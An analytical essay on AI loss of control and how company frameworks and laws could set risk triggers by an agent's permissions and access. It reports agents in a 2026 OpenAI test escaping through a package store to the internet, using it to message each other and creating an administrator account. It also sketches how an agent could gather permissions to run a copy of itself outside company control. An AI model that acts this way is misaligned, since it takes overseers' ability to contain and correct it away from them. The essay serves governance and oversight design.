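In their fourth premise, Stix and colleagues claim that loss of control could happen even if researchers solved alignment. Their example of a pure malfunction is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, when asked about a certain very rare string of text, could respond by explaining the word "distribute". Nobody had trained the models to do this, and no hidden goal caused it. Stix and colleagues argue that such faults are usually unknown until they occur, so nobody could show in advance that a system would have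 none while in use.

It is convincing that AI systems will have faults, because all complicated software does, but the claim that one of those faults would cause loss of control is conjecture. A misaligned system might hide its actions, copy itself or resist repair, whereas a fault alone would not give a system a reason to do any of these. A fault in a system that runs a power grid could still do enormous damage before anyone contained it. It is much harder to see how a fault alone could do permanent damage on the largest scale, unless the system held one of a few positions, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

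Still, pure malfunctions are a good reason to care about position. O(m, p) already includes almost anything a fault could make a system do, because the system could also do it on purpose. A restriction that removes a catastrophe from O therefore protects against both faults and bad motives, while solving alignment would protect only against bad motives.

The last step of the argument depends mostly on the word "eventually". Stix and colleagues describe their map of future pathways as theoretical, and they "speculate" that most pathways from a state of vulnerability lead to loss of control. But the number of pathways on a map doesn't show how likely each one is. They compare every deployment to a roll of the dice without estimating the odds. If each of 1,000 independent deployments had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing loss of control, the chance of at least one doing so would be 63 per cent.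 If each had a one-in-10-million chance, it would be 0.01 per cent. They get from "nobody can prove we are safe" to "we should assume we are not" by applying the precautionary principle, a rule for how to act when evidence is missing.

Stix and colleagues' conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because "loss of control" here includes the bounded kind, which people can eventually contain. Someone could accept all five steps, expect several very expensive disasters, and still doubt that the critical point will ever come, so the argument doesn't show that it is inevitable. Given the pressures, they consider it implausible that society will avoid the state of vulnerability, but they still recommend trying to avoid it as the most robust option today.

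### One permission at a time

The third objection is that developers can easily move the threshold. A company can raise it by removing a permission, but can also lower it by adding one, and may not notice when it has granted too much. Stix and colleagues hold that every change in a system's capabilities, context, affordances or permissions changes its risk profile and requires a new judgement, but few organisations will make that judgement each time someone asks for access to a folder.

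Suppose an agent could cause an uncorrectable catastrophe by running a copy of itself beyond the company's reach, and needs three things to do so: permission to read its weights, permission to launch jobs that can send them, and a connection to an outside machine. Staff could grant these in any order, and the agent and its position together become critical when the last is granted. If the connection comes last, the request might be for access to a website with software documentation. A reviewer who compares the new position with last week's sees one small change and may reasonably approve it. The reviewer would see all three changes only by comparing the new position with the one the assessor originally approved.

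A definition by level of intelligence seems to have an advantage over one by permissions, because a company knows when it has a new model to test. Training a frontier model takes months and a great deal of money, while an administrator can grant a permission in a minute. That permission may be hard to take back once people have built their work around it. In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom similarly says that shutting down an AI is not necessarily easy once people have grown dependent on it, and compares it to the internet, which has no obvious off switch.

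But capability thresholds often contain assumptions about use, and those can change just as gradually. One of Google DeepMind's 2025 thresholds for AI research, which Stix and colleagues quote, applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" to a rate substantially above the historical one. If two companies had identical models, only the one that used its model this way would cross the threshold. It could do so gradually, as one team after another gave its experiments to the model, and nobody could confirm the crossing until progress had already sped up.

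Anthropic defined its threshold as the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work, but that work requires access to the company's code, computers and colleagues. A tester has to decide how much of that access to give the model, and a model that fails with only a command line might pass with the full set of internal tools. If the company adds those tools after the test, the result may no longer hold, even if the model has had no further training.

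The objection is right that permissions can accumulate unnoticed, but a capability threshold doesn't avoid the problem. A company that watches only its models' test scores will miss the same accumulation, and has less reason to look for it because its threshold doesn't include permissions. If the threshold is defined by position, the company at least knows which records to check. It can also withdraw a permission it granted by mistake, which is usually easier than removing an ability from a trained model, but it has to find the mistake before the agent uses the permission.

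## Writing position into company frameworks and laws

A company that defines its threshold by position must specify which changes create a duty to act. Drafters can choose among four main kinds of trigger. A *capability* trigger starts a duty when a model becomes able to do something, such as help a novice make a weapon. A *use* trigger starts one when people give the model certain work or rely on it heavily. An *access* trigger depends on what the model can reach or is permitted to do, and a *release* trigger depends on whether outsiders can use the model. Many existing rules combine two or more of these triggers, and some leave their most important term undefined.

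### Capability and release

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of capability. A model has High capability in an area if it "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability if it "could introduce unprecedented new pathways". A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, so the requirement depends on both capability and release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never releases it.

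OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets several criteria, including that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". This is close to the uncorrectable harm that defines the critical point. But in April 2025 OpenAI tracked only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It listed some abilities that would help a model escape control, such as replicating by itself and undermining safeguards, as "Research Categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests.

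Neither level depends on what a particular copy of the model can reach. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI added a monitoring rule that does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rule as covering reinforcement learning and evaluations "involving tools for models of Sol capability or higher". It applies only if a model is at least as capable as Sol and has tools. When OpenAI found in August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers, so a company has a financial reason to draft such a rule narrowly.

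OpenAI was also looking to revise the Preparedness Framework that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages in a model's life: research in sandboxes, practical work by OpenAI's staff, and use by the public. A model needs a safety review before it enters each new stage, and OpenAI considers whether its protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". The model's weights may stay the same when it moves from a sandbox to an employee's computer, so the change in its position prompts this review.

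However, a model's access can grow within a single stage. OpenAI acknowledges that once a model is in internal use, staff can connect it to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. They could add these connections one at a time without moving the model to another stage. The review at the start of the stage therefore has to cover the widest access that staff could later grant, which may be much wider than the model's access on its first day.

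OpenAI's most recent proposal is again based on capability. Around the start of December 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. To set the limits, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also does not measure position at all, since a model that has just received an administrator's password predicts text no better than before. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model, which would partly account for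 its position. The proposal leaves open who would enforce these rules.

### Reliance and use

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in writing position into the threshold itself. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, lists four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons and depend on capability alone. Another covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A system crosses this threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

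This threshold depends on a system's use, access and capability, but not its motive, because it concerns what the system could do if directed towards that goal. It therefore resembles the definition of a critical pair, but is more cautious because a system can cross it by making a later catastrophe much more likely, even if it could never cause one itself. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used extensively inside AI companies, where they might manipulate their successors' training or the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

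The policy does not define "highly", "extensive" or "moderate" numerically, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether a system has crossed the threshold. It recommends that any developer whose systems have crossed it make a strong argument that they will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. Anthropic itself plans to describe its systems, its monitoring and the overall risk in its regular risk reports. It has committed to delaying development only in certain situations, for example if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

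The remaining threshold, for automated research, can be met in either of two ways. The first concerns capability and is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second concerns results and is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the doubling and further acceleration likely.

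Results near the threshold are hard to interpret. For example, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was slightly below a doubling, but its confidence interval extended well above that. Version 3.4 also makes clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic could therefore hand over more and more of its research to AI without meeting the second half, as long as something else slowed the work by as much as AI sped it up.

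Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold also depends on results, since it applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development". According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of company frameworks, corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council then review and approve a response plan. If the trigger is an acceleration that has already happened, the council meets after the model has had the access it needed to produce one.

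Companies have a reason to accept this, because capability thresholds have become hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate an entry-level researcher's work, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so its duty to write one no longer depended on whether the model could automate that work.

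### What the laws say about use inside the company

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Lawmakers had to decide whether the laws apply to a model that nobody outside the company uses, a question that a company can leave to its own judgement. Kwon and Casper compared how the laws treated such models as of January 2026.

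California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer's duty to publish a transparency report begins when it releases a model. But both laws also require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and to send regulators a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter. Developers must review their assessments when they decide to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally".

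Neither statute defines "extensively", which might refer to the number of people or agents involved, the length of time, or how much the company relies on the results. Companies have set their own criteria. Anthropic's risk reports cover unreleased models that the company determines could pose significantly greater risks than those already reported. At a minimum, they must cover any unreleased model deployed for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic said that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area it measured, so an unreleased model could have run all 30,000 agents on the company's internal platform in August without meeting that minimum. Anthropic could still have included the model if it determined that the risks were significantly greater.

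OpenAI's answer is vaguer. In May, the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers models the company has released and "in some cases" those it uses internally, with respect to the risk that they circumvent oversight.

The EU's AI Act covers internal use less directly. Its duties begin when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying the system "for own use". Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, a provider who builds a general-purpose model into such a system should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models that developers use internally, because these models usually come with tools and connections. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research,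 but they think that using AI to speed up commercial model development would not qualify. They also caution that key boundaries remain untested.

The EU's Code of Practice has the clearest access trigger in any of these regimes. Providers must evaluate a model again when its training compute, inference compute or affordances pass certain thresholds. They must also update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, and the Code cites "access to additional tools" as an example. But the detailed report is due only for models that the provider places on the market. For purely internal models, Kwon and Casper say, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures and reports of serious incidents. This seems to conflict with Recital 97, which seems to count many of those internal models as placed on the market. A regulator or a court may eventually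 have to decide whether they are.

By contrast, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would forbid developers who don't comply from deploying models, but it defines deployment as access "outside the custody of the developer". The ban would therefore not stop a developer from using a model it kept to itself, though the developer would still have to give the government information about the model.

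### Gaps that remain after the duty begins

Defining internal use would close only the first of the three gaps that Kwon and Casper identify. The second arises because rules require assessments at fixed points while the company keeps changing the system. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March, the system may be very different, but no new duty has arisen if the company judged each change immaterial individually. California and New York limit the delay by requiring a quarterly summary, but they let the company write the criteria for when a modified model needs a new disclosure. The EU's Code is quicker in principle because events trigger its duties, but the provider decides whether an event has "materially undermined" its earlier argument for safety.

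The third gap is that regulators can't see how developers use models internally, because internal use produces none of the public signals that a release does. Even a regulator with the power to demand code and weights may not know there is anything to ask about. New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to register, though the register lists companies and not the systems they run. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, but protects employees who report concerns. Neither state has an independent way to check the quarterly summaries.

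Outside evaluators have since begun to assess models inside companies, though by agreement and not because the law requires it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed contracts on 16 November 2026 for four organisations to assess its models during training and internal use. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI checking claims, including that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to hide an unfavourable finding. Apollo can't publish what it learns only from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it. thezvi welcomes the programme but considers it weaker than Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The programme is still a large improvement on a confidential summary, but it will last only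 as long as OpenAI chooses to continue it.

### A safety case before training continues

Models that train with live tools can do damage before anyone deploys them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This requirement would apply whatever score the model had reached and whether or not anyone planned to release it.

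OpenAI ideally wants the documentation to amount to a safety case, which the aviation and nuclear industries already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". On that definition, a safety case is incomplete if it leaves out the model's position, however well the model scores on tests.

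Much of what OpenAI recommends concerns a model's position. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to use versions of the model from partway through training to attack the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service the model could touch, including stored copies of web pages. Developers should also keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers should review each case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance as training data or to grade other models, which would help them repair a corrupted successor.

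The managers who can veto the run all work for the company that wants it to go ahead. OpenAI suggests that performance reviews hold those responsible for the run accountable for its safety case. This may help, but an outside reviewer would have less to lose by saying no. The guidelines also stop at the end of reinforcement learning. Even if a run had an excellent safety case, staff could then connect the resulting model to the company's weights and monitors, a new context that would need its own argument. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

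### Choosing a trigger

| Trigger | An example | When the company can check it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI's High and Critical levels | In tests, before anyone relies on the model | New access for an unchanged model |
| Use | "Extensively" in California and New York | Once the use has begun, or is planned | A brief use with dangerous access |
| Access | "Access to additional tools" in the EU's Code | When somebody requests the access | Access that nobody requested, and a better model with the same access |
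| Release | "Deploy" in California and New York | On the release date, which outsiders can see too | Everything the model does before then |

A capability trigger gives the earliest warning, which is a strong reason to keep one. A use trigger tracks how much people are exposed to the model's mistakes, but exposure is a poor measure of whether a mistake could be undone. For example, an agent that can edit its own monitor for one evening would not count as being in extensive use, but an access trigger would apply before the agent received that permission. The weakness of an access trigger is that outsiders can't see permissions change, and a company under pressure might call a new connection routine. Tamper-proof records would help, as they would for transcripts, because an outside assessor could compare the permissions an agent had with those the company had approved.

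Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid most of these choices by regulating the company. Their proposed law would apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing, which they expect would cover five to ten firms in the United States. They mainly argue against triggers like the one in SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024 that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer operations than that. It did so partly by using more computing power on each answer, which a training threshold does not measure.

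They also point out that training will be hard to measure once AI does research. Suppose a model above the line discovers a better design, and the company uses it to train a powerful model below the line. A law based on training compute would need a rule for whether the second model also counts as above the line. A law that covers the company would apply to both models without such a rule. It would also cover internal use without anyone having to define deployment, and could require precautions that don't belong to a single model, such as watching for insiders who might sabotage safety systems.

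This is a good way to decide who should have duties, and California and New York already do it in part by applying their rules on internal use only to large developers. It helps much less in deciding when a duty should begin, because a covered company may change its agents' permissions thousands of times a year and can't reassess everything each time. It would also miss a power company or ministry that buys a model and gives it dangerous access. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and uses still have a role, and a law that covers the company could include a rule triggered by the access a model is given.

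### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration written for this reference. No company or legislature has adopted it.

A company framework or law could set rules for "listed access", meaning the ability, directly or through another account, program or AI system, to read model weights; change another model's training data, code or tests; start jobs without a person's approval; alter or disable monitoring; or exchange data with a machine outside the developer's control. Before a developer gave an AI system listed access that its last approved assessment did not cover, or ran a different model in a position that has listed access, someone who does not work on that system would have to approve a new assessment. The assessment would have to consider the new access together with all the access the system already has. If a system obtained listed access that nobody had approved, the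 developer would have to suspend it as soon as any staff member learned of this, and could restart it only after a new assessment. The developer would also have to log every change of listed access where neither its AI systems nor the people requesting access could edit the log, and show the log to an outside assessor on request.

OpenAI's package store in the summer of 2026 is a hard case for this clause. The agents had no listed access, because nobody knew that the store offered a way onto the internet. Paragraph 1 depends on an accurate inventory, so it would not have applied when the test began.

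Paragraph 4 would have applied around 26 May, when agents reached the internet and an internal team noticed forbidden access. OpenAI would have had to suspend the agents then, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff who notice such an incident may not realise that a rule covers it, so the developer would have to train them to recognise the items on the list.

The events of 27 June show a mistake in the drafting. Responders found agents using the store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The clause would not have changed that advice, because its list doesn't include exchanging messages with other agents. Paragraph 2 should also include the ability to communicate with AI systems from which the developer meant to isolate the agent.

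On 5 July, responders found an administrator account that agents had created. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing two days later. If that account had let the agents gain any listed access, the clause would have required a new assessment before the restart. An assessor who only read the new configuration would probably have approved it, but agents soon escaped again through flaws that OpenAI had not found. To have a fair chance of finding those flaws, the assessor would have needed to have an equally capable model try to escape. Paragraph 3 should therefore require that test whenever a system restarts after an escape.
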